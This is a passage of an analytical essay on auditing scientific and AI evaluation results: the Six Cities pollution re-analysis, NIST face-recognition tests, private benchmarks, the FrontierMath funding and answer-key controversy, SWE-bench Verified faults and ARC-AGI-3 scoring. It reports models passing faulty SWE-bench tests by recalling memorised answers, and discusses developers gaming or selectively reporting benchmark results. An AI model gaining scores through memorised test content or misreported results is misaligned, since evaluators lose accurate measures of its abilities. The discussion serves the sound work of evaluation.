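The estimate stayed near 1.28 however the team adjusted for smoking and the other factors that critics had worried about. Using yearly pollution levels instead of one long-term average had a much larger effect, halving the estimated excess risk from 32% to 16%. The institute's reviewers thought this might mean that exposure in the distant past does more harm than recent exposure, but measurement errors made them unsure. The re-analysis therefore supports the existence of the association more strongly than its published size.

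Access to individual records also let the team look for patterns that the original researchers had not reported. The relative risk was 1.45 among Six Cities subjects who had not finished high school, but 0.97, effectively no association, among those with more than a high school education. The estimate for lung cancer fell from 1.37 to 1.05 when the team added new measures of how dirty and how carcinogenic each person's job was, although the original estimate had been too uncertain to rule out no effect.

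The American Cancer Society data covered 154 cities, which allowed the team to test whether features of the cities themselves affected the association between fine particles and deaths. Most, including income and water hardness, made little difference. The association weakened when the team added sulphur dioxide, a gas that often comes from the same sources as fine particles, and also when they allowed for similarities between neighbouring cities.

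The institute's reviewers raised one objection that access to the records could not answer. Most analyses in the Six Cities study used a single pollution average for each city, so they had only six data points for pollution, and the reviewers thought this too few to justify the regression or its margins of error. Outsiders could have made this criticism from the published article's description of the design, though they needed the records to find the programming faults.

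The original researchers welcomed the result but disliked the second part of the project, which they called "an attempt to bludgeon the data until they succumbed". They argued that anyone who tries dozens or hundreds of models will eventually find some that weaken a real association by chance. The warning is fair, and it applies equally to a critic who re-analyses a capability test in many ways and reports the least flattering score. Krewski's team partly guarded against this problem, because the institute presented the analysis plan for public comment before the work began and published the results of the many models together.

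The argument continued after the re-analysis. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule, 2012) reports that Moolgavkar returned to the subject in 2005 and 2007. Although he had sat on the panel, he questioned whether the effects of smoking and similar factors stay proportional over time, as the Cox model assumes, and whether risk rises in a straight line with pollution. By then the dispute was about particular modelling choices rather than whether records that no outsider had seen could be trusted.

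### The EPA's transparency rule

The EPA later considered requiring open data for the studies behind its regulations. Its April 2018 proposal would have required the agency to ensure that the dose-response data (data on how harm changes with exposure) behind its most important studies were publicly available. A March 2020 revision allowed for data that outsiders could see under restricted access. Under the final rule, published on 6 January 2021, the agency would have given more weight to studies whose data were available for independent validation, and its administrator could grant exemptions.

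Supporters called studies with unavailable data "secret science" and argued that people who bear the cost of a regulation should be able to have the evidence for it checked. Opponents replied that long-term health studies depend on confidential records, so the rule would push aside some of the best evidence about pollution. *Court Strikes Down Trump Administration's Censored Science Rule* (2021), from the Environmental Defense Fund, the lead plaintiff, described the rule's end as good news for the agency's ability to use rigorous science. The opponents' case was strongest against the 2018 proposal, which treated publishing the data as the way to make a study checkable. The Six Cities re-analysis had already shown that outsiders can check a study thoroughly even if its data are not published. The opponents' case was weaker against the final version, but many older studies had no arrangement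 for restricted access, and setting one up costs money.

The courts never settled this argument. The EPA had put the final rule into effect on the day of publication, two weeks before a new president took office. An agency can do this with a rule about its internal procedure, but a substantive rule normally has to wait. Judge Brian Morris found that the agency had misclassified the rule and rushed it illegally, according to *Committee Members Celebrate Vacating of EPA Rule to Censor Science* (Office of Rep. Suzanne Bonamici, 2021). He also expressed "significant doubt" that the EPA had properly issued it, according to *Judge scraps Trump's 'secret science' rule* (E&E News). The new administration then told the court that the agency had lacked the authority to make the rule and asked the court to vacate it. Morris granted the request on 1 February, less than four weeks after the rule took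 effect (*Environmental Defense Fund v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, 2021).

### Certifying results from restricted data

The Health Effects Institute spent $899,046 on the re-analysis, which took about two years. The original researchers thought such a process should be reserved for unusually serious cases. A much smaller check can establish whether the published numbers follow from the data. The French certification service cascad, founded by academics in economics and finance, offers this check for studies that use restricted data, such as tax records. A researcher submits the code, and a reviewer with access to the secure data centre reruns it and compares the output with the tables and figures in the article. If the results match, cascad issues a certificate that a journal editor can rely on without seeing the data.

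A cascad certificate confirms only that a paper's results can be reproduced. A reviewer who reruns the code will get the same wrong answer if the author chose a poor model or the data contain errors. A similar certificate for a capability test would catch a miscalculated or invented score, but not a faulty answer key or unreported attempts with other variants of the AI model.

### How NIST tests face recognition

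In face recognition tests, NIST withholds its photographs so that vendors cannot tune their software to them, and the vendors regard their algorithms as trade secrets. NIST originally called the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now runs the recognition tests as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. The testing procedure has four steps.

1. NIST publishes a protocol and a software interface. The interface specifies the functions that a vendor's program must offer, such as turning a photograph into a template (a numerical summary of a face) and comparing two templates.
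2. A vendor builds its algorithm to fit the interface and sends NIST a compiled program. NIST can run the program but does not receive the source code or the training data.
3. NIST runs every program on its own computers with the same sequestered photographs. The vendor does not see them, either before the test or afterwards.
4. NIST compares the program's decisions with the recorded identities and publishes the error rates under the vendor's name.

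The reports use two main error rates. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that the program accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that it rejects. A vendor can lower one rate by letting the other rise, so NIST compares programs' false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues regard this programme as the gold standard for assessing face recognition. They attribute its reputation to NIST's lack of a commercial stake, its open invitation to vendors, its standard measures and its willingness to publish unwelcome findings, such as differences in error rates between demographic groups. They are less impressed by how much NIST discloses about the tasks, and rate the publicity of the programme's design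 as only moderate.

Outsiders do not need to understand an algorithm to trust its measured error rate, because NIST has it and can run it as often as necessary. This is a useful precedent for testing AI models, whose inner workings developers also keep secret. However, NIST runs the algorithm where the photographs are held, whereas testers of a commercial AI model usually send their questions to the developer.

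### Criticisms of the photographs and labels

In Slate in 2019, Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected to the sources of the photographs. NIST's collections included pictures of visa applicants, arrested people who had since died and sexually exploited children. These people had not agreed to help companies improve face recognition. Keeping the photographs secret protects them from further exposure, but also makes it hard for them to learn that NIST is using their pictures or to object.

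Visa photographs and police mugshots mostly show a person facing the camera in good light, so a low error rate on them is a poor guide to performance on street-camera footage. NIST uses several kinds of image for this reason.

The labels can also be wrong. In its 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST lacked racial categories for many foreign-born people and used their country of birth instead, which is a crude measure of race in countries with mixed populations. Identity labels can also contain errors. If the police have one man on file under two names, a correct match between his photographs is counted as a false match.

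Such mistakes matter most for the best programs. Suppose a program compares ten million pairs that supposedly show different people and accepts 100 of them as matches. Its false match rate appears to be 1 in 100,000. If 20 of the 100 pairs actually show the same person under two names, the program made only 80 errors, and the reported rate is a quarter too high. A vendor never sees the pairs, so it cannot check them for such mistakes. NIST can, but its reports would be more convincing if an independent auditor also inspected the pairs, as Hoover's team did with the death certificates.

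### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues use NIST's tests and the SAT, the American college admissions exam, as models for AI evaluation. They divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining results into one score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it measures that ability. They recommend keeping the content private and making the design public.

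The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps its active questions confidential and supervises the exam to prevent cheating. It publishes detailed test specifications and validity studies, some of which measure how well scores predict college grades in different demographic groups. A university can therefore judge whether the score is useful without seeing any questions.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that AI testers need stricter secrecy than the College Board. A student remembers only part of an exam, whereas a company can log every question sent to its model. The College Board can also check an exam's validity by waiting a year and comparing scores with grades, but a developer testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon cannot wait to see whether someone does. It has to rely on weaker evidence, such as a comparison with the scores of human experts.

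The division between content and design is not always clear. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content, which should stay private, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria and scoring methods among the things to disclose. In discussing Chatbot Arena, they also recommend hiding the rules for reporting results, which would make it harder to detect the kind of selective reporting they criticize Meta for there. Their definition also does not mention the scaffold. Disclosure, one of the four conditions of publicity, has to cover the scoring method, the scaffold and the reporting rules, because outsiders cannot build a comparable test without them.

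### Does secrecy reduce gaming?

Truong and colleagues use an argument from economics to support private content. They treat evaluation as a game in which the tester first chooses a test, and the developer then decides how to divide its effort between improving the model in general and preparing it for the test. If the developer knows exactly what the test rewards, preparing for it often takes less effort than improving the model in general.

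One of the models they cite, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), concerns an agent who does not know how much each part of the work will count. A simple example shows the effect. Suppose that a developer divides one unit of effort between coding (a) and medicine (b), and that its reward is

w · a + (1 − w) · b

If the developer knows that w, the weight on coding, is 0.8, it puts everything into coding and receives 0.8. If w is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, putting everything into coding gives 0.5 on average, while an even split gives 0.5 for certain. A developer that dislikes risk therefore chooses the even split, so the tester gets a more balanced model by hiding the weights. Ederer and colleagues found that hiding them can beat the best transparent scheme when the agent dislikes risk and knows more than the tester about which tasks it finds easy.

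Another result, by Braverman and Garg (2020), supports adding randomness to the test itself. Truong and colleagues apply it to a hidden set of questions that changes over time, so that the same model might get a different score on a second attempt. The result gives less support to a hidden set that never changes, so they advise testers to rotate questions or write new ones.

Truong and colleagues also report, in an appendix, results that count against secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) showed that hiding a classification rule can make its results less accurate if the tester does not know what the people being tested believe about the rule. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) studied groups that pool their experience to work out a hidden rule, and found that groups with different information differ in how well they can improve. By analogy, a large company that submits many models to a secret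 benchmark can learn more about it than a small one that submits a single model.

The argument applies only if the tester and the developer are different parties. A developer that writes and runs its own test has the strongest motive to game it and already knows its contents. Keeping the test secret from outsiders does nothing to discourage that developer from gaming it, though it may still help to prevent misuse or leaks.

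A tester that seems neutral can also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which ranks models on private tests and, unlike NIST, also sells training data to model developers. If that data resembles the test questions, Scale AI's customers have an advantage that outsiders cannot see.

### Leakage against reproducibility

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue for stricter secrecy. They say testers should treat an evaluation as leaked once anyone has shared its data online or sent the data to a model over a network. By this standard, any published benchmark counts as leaked. They would choose robustness to leakage over reproducibility if testers could not have both.

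They propose repeating the procedure instead of the test. In an AI competition, many teams work at the same time on a task that is new to all of them. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, can run the submitted models on computers without network access. The organisers can also set questions whose answers nobody yet knows. In one competition, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published laboratory results. In another, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software faults reported in the meantime.

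Sculley and colleagues draw on more than a decade of competitions to show how easily test data leak. In one competition, teams had to find artificial signals in radio telescope recordings, but the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so the timestamps revealed the answers. In another, on predicting earthquakes, several teams improved their scores by using a research paper that had described the test data with a graph and some summary statistics. The earthquake case complicates the proposal to combine private content with public design, because a detailed description of a test can reveal part of its content. Testers have to check what a competitor could infer from each statistic they publish.

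These cases also support outside scrutiny. Careful organisers had missed the faults, and the competitors found them because they had material to examine and a reason to look. A secret test that only its owner examines may contain similar faults that nobody finds.

Sculley and colleagues work or worked at Google's competition platform, Kaggle, so they have an interest in concluding that competitions are the gold standard. They also report evidence that leakage is not always so damaging. Recht and colleagues (2019) retested image recognition models on new pictures after researchers had used the same public benchmark heavily for years, and the models' ranking barely changed. Sculley and colleagues reply that generative models are different, because people expect them to handle entirely new tasks and their training data may include the test. This is reasonable, but it does not establish how much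 leakage distorts any particular score.

Their choice between robustness and reproducibility is also too stark. Publishing a test makes it vulnerable to leakage, but a result can be reproduced without publishing the test. Krewski's team reproduced the Six Cities estimate under a confidentiality agreement, and an auditor could regrade stored transcripts without sending any questions to a model. Some testers already use a compromise that Sculley and colleagues describe. The FACTS Grounding benchmark publishes half of its questions and withholds the rest. Outsiders can study the public half, and a model that does much better on that half than on the private one has probably seen the public questions.

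### What a developer's own test lacks

In an internal capability test, the developer writes or buys the questions, chooses the scaffold, runs the model and decides what to publish. The Six Cities researchers had similar control over their study until 1997, when they gave up an important part of it. The Health Effects Institute chose the people who examined the records and committed to publishing whatever analyses they made. A developer that hires its own reviewer and approves the reviewer's report keeps that control. Critics such as Moolgavkar and Lipfert also took part, which gave opponents of the study a reason to believe the result. A reviewer chosen for friendliness could not have given them one.

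NIST gains nothing from a high score, and it gives every vendor the same test under the same conditions. A developer's internal score usually has neither advantage, so readers cannot use it to rank the model against others. NIST also publishes poor results under the vendor's name, whereas a developer can leave out of its report a test on which its model did poorly.

A developer could adopt several of these features without publishing any test questions. It could keep its transcripts and a list of every run, let an outside body choose the auditor, and agree in advance that the auditor may publish any errors it finds. The schedule would be harder to copy. The Six Cities re-analysis took about two years and appeared seven years after the original study, while developers now often replace a model within months. An audit of a capability test therefore has to be much narrower, or begin before the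 developer releases the model.

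## FrontierMath, whose private problems belonged to a company under test

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, tests language models on FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems private to prevent contamination and, like NIST, does not build the systems it tests. But OpenAI, one of the companies under test, paid for most of the problems and owns them. The public learned of OpenAI's involvement only on the day the company announced a record score.

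### How the test works

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, which Epoch sorts into four tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as ranging from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4 before Epoch corrected it in June 2026. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

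Every problem has a definite answer that a computer can check, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The model may reason and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. A grading program then awards one point or none. The current limit is a million tokens per problem, and a model that has used 660,000 must submit an answer in its next message. Epoch publishes the prompt, the code, 12 sample problems and logs of models' attempts at them.

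Grading takes little effort because nobody has to read a proof, but the score depends entirely on the stored answers. If one is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit. A model can also earn the point by guessing. One contributor to the benchmark, commenting on the LessWrong forum essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that the problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess.

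### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3, after the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It asked before presenting FrontierMath in November 2024, but received permission only ahead of OpenAI's announcement of its new model o3 on 20 December.

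OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the FrontierMath problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports. The sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see them.

The rest came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong that contributors had not known who was funding the benchmark. Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, then wrote that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly were unaware that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most were not sure they would have taken part had they known, according to TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from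 OpenAI* (2025).

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He acknowledged that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said the company had agreed verbally not to train models on them. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. The contract only partly excuses Epoch, because it prevented the institute from naming OpenAI but, by Epoch's own account, not from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

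### The promise and the holdout

A verbal promise leaves no document for outsiders to examine, and a promise not to train on the problems would not rule out every use of them. A developer could compare several versions of a model on the problems and keep the best, or write similar problems and train on those. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Meyer (2025) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus demanded that OpenAI disclose any direct or indirect use. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, replied publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and had downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data. If this is true, it answers Marcus as far as o3 is concerned, but outsiders had only McAleese's statement to rely on.

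Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested o3 on a holdout, a set of problems withheld from OpenAI. Epoch's descriptions of this set conflicted. Besiroglu wrote of an "unseen-by-OpenAI" holdout as if it already existed, while Glazer said Epoch was still developing it. In its official statement, Epoch then said it was finalising 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions.

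The economist Paul Romer objected that this was not the test Glazer had promised. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argues that a fair test of o3 would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He is right that the final arrangement was weaker than the one Besiroglu had described. A company that has a problem in advance can ask mathematicians to solve it, or train its model on the theory needed to solve it. Withholding the solutions still prevents the company from copying the answer key into its training data, and makes it harder to score its own models on those problems.

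Epoch made a better arrangement for Tier 4, which OpenAI also funded. OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the original 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, five of them held out. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. If OpenAI had trained the model on its copies, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage from access, but the result is evidence against a large one.

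### Unequal access among the companies

OpenAI can run most of FrontierMath on its own models, including unfinished ones, as often as it likes. Its rivals have to rely on Epoch, which may test any company's models and publish the results. Epoch may not share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. This gives OpenAI an advantage even if it keeps its promise, because it can measure whether a change makes a model better at advanced mathematics, while its rivals have to build their own measure.

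Epoch has also had to make separate arrangements with OpenAI's rivals. For data security, it ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the servers of another company, Fireworks. xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4, and Google commissioned the evaluation reported in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Epoch says it kept editorial control in both cases. These payments also create a conflict of interest, but Epoch disclosed them with the results, which it had failed to do with OpenAI's.

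OpenAI's privileged access has not guaranteed it first place. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own result for the released version of o3, which was well below OpenAI's claim, as Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports. Epoch measured 10%, according to *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks*. OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch used 290. If both sets are treated as random draws from a larger pool, the 95% interval for the difference is

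0.252 − 0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.252 × 0.748 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 0.152 ± 0.072

or about 8 to 22 points, so chance is a poor explanation. At least four things differed between the two tests.

| Difference | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch, April 2025 | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | A demonstration version | The released o3 | Only the released version |
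| Compute | "Aggressive" settings, amount undisclosed | A fixed token limit | Only Epoch's limit |
| Scaffold | Internal | Epoch's own, with a published prompt and code | Only Epoch's scaffold |
| Problems | 180 in the set of November 2024 | 290 in the private set of February 2025 | The number of problems, but not their content |

OpenAI has confirmed the first two differences. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Mark Chen, its research chief, had mentioned the "aggressive test-time compute settings" when he announced the 25% score in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests the scaffold and the choice of problems as further explanations.

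Compute is probably the largest factor. Glazer pointed out that OpenAI's o3 announcement gave two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, so Epoch's result is close to OpenAI's lower figure. A smaller model, o3-mini, shows a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. Glazer, who had the model's reasoning from the 32% run, described it as extremely long and said the model used the extra length to catch its errors and start again. Epoch's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it, which implies a limit of about 100,000 tokens when it tested o3.

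The change of problems is unlikely to explain the gap on its own. If the 290 problems included the earlier 180, a system that solved 45 of those 180 would score at least 45/290, or 15.5%, even if it failed the other 110. Up to ten of the earlier problems may have moved to the public sample, which could lower this minimum to 12%. The system would still have to fail nearly every added problem to come near Epoch's result.

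Epoch could measure the effect of the different problems by running the released o3 on both sets, but only OpenAI could rerun the December version. The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI invented its score or trained on the problems. The 25.2% was the score of a system that nobody outside the company could use, and OpenAI did not state what it cost to run. OpenAI could have published the model version, the token budget and the scaffold without revealing any problems.

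### Errors in 42% of the problems

For FrontierMath's first year and a half, Epoch corrected errors a few at a time. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. The first had a faulty grading program, so Epoch regraded the answers that models had already submitted, and five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each gained a point. The second problem was itself wrong, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Each point was worth about 2% of the Tier 4 score.

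On 11 May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. It did not name the AI system or the reviewers in the announcement.

The review found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June.

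| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports an earlier estimate that about one in 20 problems were faulty, although secondary accounts of that estimate differ. Sampling error can hardly explain the gap between that figure and 42%. If 42% of the problems were faulty and a reviewer who caught every fault examined 20 at random, the chance of finding no more than one would be about 3 in 10,000. Unless Epoch had changed what it counted as an error, the earlier reviewers must have examined faulty problems and passed them.

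Epoch keeps the old scores on a separate page marked as out of date. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch retested a selection of notable models on the corrected problems. Scores rose across the board and the ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if models had mostly lost points they deserved on the faulty problems. A model that could solve 90% of sound problems but got no credit on faulty ones would have scored about 52% on the original benchmark, while a model that could solve 2% would have lost less than one percentage point. The errors therefore had little effect on the scores of weak models but hid much of the ability of strong ones. Readers who used the old scores to judge how far AI was from research mathematics would have overestimated the distance.

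### SWE-bench, a public benchmark with similar faults

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair software, and its 500 tasks are public. Each task asks the model to fix a fault reported in an open-source Python project. The model can't see the tests used to check its repair, and it succeeds only if the repaired program passes all of them. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Software engineers had first reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, with three reviewers per task, and discarded the faulty ones.

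In February 2026 OpenAI announced that many of the remaining tasks were faulty too. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests passed only solutions with details that the task did not require, such as a function with a particular name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description, and the other 5.1% had various faults.

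These 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recite details of the official repairs. Memorised answers can thus hide faulty tests on a public benchmark by letting models pass them.

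OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and reported scores on its public tasks. It had also searched that benchmark for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete official repair. These results eased concern about leaks but did not show that the tests accepted every correct repair.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and sells models that are evaluated on it, so readers have reason to check OpenAI's audit of the benchmark. They can, because OpenAI names some of the faulty tasks and anyone can run their tests. An engineer who disagrees can publish a repair and show that it passes the tests. A mathematician who doubts one of Epoch's 135 corrections cannot look at the problem unless it is one of the 12 in the public sample or one the mathematician wrote.

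### Did secrecy delay the discovery?

FrontierMath was corrected about 19 months after its announcement, and OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release. Two benchmarks are too few to measure the effect of secrecy, but this comparison provides no evidence that publishing FrontierMath's problems would have led to a full audit much sooner.

The LessWrong essay's author, a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, noticed that FrontierMath's first public sample problem contained a nonsensical formula. He found the fault in five minutes, although the problem had been online for four months and apparently nobody had reported it. The mathematician who wrote the problem thanked him and corrected it, but argued that the intended meaning was clear enough from the context. Another problem in the public set of February 2025 kept an error until January 2026. Several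 models had given the correct answer to the problem as written, but the grader had rejected it.

Publication lets outsiders look for errors, but few people have both the expertise and a reason to check someone else's answer key. Better models may have mattered more than access in exposing errors. When models fail almost every problem, a wrong answer in the key looks just like a hard problem. Once several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key becomes suspect. Models can also help with the checking, as they did in Epoch's review.

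Secrecy limited who could check the problems for errors. Apart from Epoch, OpenAI was best placed to find them, because it had most of the solutions and its models lost points whenever the answer key was wrong. Its rivals' models lost points too, but the rivals couldn't read the problems to find out why. A company in OpenAI's position could also keep quiet about the errors it found, and would then know better than its rivals how good everyone's models were. Epoch published the number of errors and corrected the scores, so it partly met the condition of criticism. But the critics were insiders, so everyone else has to take the corrections on trust.

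An independent mathematician with access to the problems could have checked a random sample of the answer key in 2024, much as the auditors of the Six Cities study checked 250 questionnaires. The early checks missed so many errors that the mathematician would have had to solve each sampled problem afresh, which takes hours or days. Even so, checking 20 problems would probably have been enough to show that the key was unreliable.

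Glazer doubted whether keeping FrontierMath private was worth the trouble it caused in explaining the results. He suggested collecting about 30 new problems a month, testing all the models on them at once and then publishing the problems. Outsiders could then check every answer soon after the test, though Epoch would need a steady supply of good problems.

In September 2026 Epoch tried another approach with a benchmark of 68 mathematical conjectures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* explains that models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The problems are public, so anyone can check a claimed solution, and there is no answer key to steal or get wrong. Translating a conjecture into Lean can still introduce errors. AI systems translated 18 of the 68, and Epoch, whose staff are not Lean experts, warns that some translations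 may be faulty.

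## ARC-AGI-3, where two scaffolds gave one model two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 small video games that tests whether an AI system can work out unfamiliar rules by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, keeps 110 of the games private but publishes its scaffolds. In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 private games with two scaffolds. The model's best score was 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with the other. Outsiders know much more about how these two tests differed than about how the two tests of o3 on FrontierMath did.

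### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a series of levels on a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player moves by pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell, and nothing changes between moves. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

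The score depends on how many moves the system needs compared with people. ARC Prize had about ten members of the public play each game for the first time. The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. If the baseline is h and the AI system takes a moves, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose that a system matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many moves on the next two and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is

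(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%

The benchmark score is the average over all games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the score for any level to 115%. The formula in the foundation's paper squares the ratio after capping it at 1.15, which would allow 132%. This slip has little effect because no game can score more than 100%, but readers can find it because the rules are public.

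When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one public game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A system that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical person.

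### Private games and the rules for verified scores

| Set | Games | Use | Who can see the games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 25 | Demonstration and research | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 55 | Official scores of commercial models | ARC Prize; the model's provider receives them on its servers |
| Fully private | 55 | The ARC Prize competition | ARC Prize and a few trusted parties |

ARC Prize does not put public-set scores on its official leaderboard, because anyone can prepare for the public games. To show this, it released a "harness" that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human players' moves. But outside researchers have little else to work with. *Schema* (2026), for example, evaluates only on the public games because ARC Prize does not release the others for general academic use.

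ARC Prize made the private games different from the public ones because it suspects that leading models were trained heavily on puzzles like those in its earlier benchmarks. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code, but the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colours.

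Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation produces a verified score by running the model itself, once, with open-source code, and it publishes the settings. Providers must agree not to retain the games. Some of the foundation's donors are AI companies, but the policy gives them no privileged access to private games and no say over publication. Three academics review the methods, though not every result. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains how anyone can run a model on the available games and get a scorecard and a recording.

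This arrangement meets the disclosure condition well but the access condition only partly. ARC Prize is independent of the companies it tests, apart from their donations, but the policy does not provide for outsiders to inspect the private games or rerun a verified test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes game-by-game results only for the public set.

Even the relative difficulty of the sets is unclear. The paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, while the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. This matters because ARC Prize looks for signs of leakage by comparing a model's scores on the two sets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard. That fits the paper's description better, but one model's scores are not enough to establish which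 set is harder.

Protecting private tasks can also lower a score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes an outside system that scored 72.9% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Land reports that the ban on data retention made the system less accurate than it was on the public puzzles.

### What each scaffold carries from one move to the next

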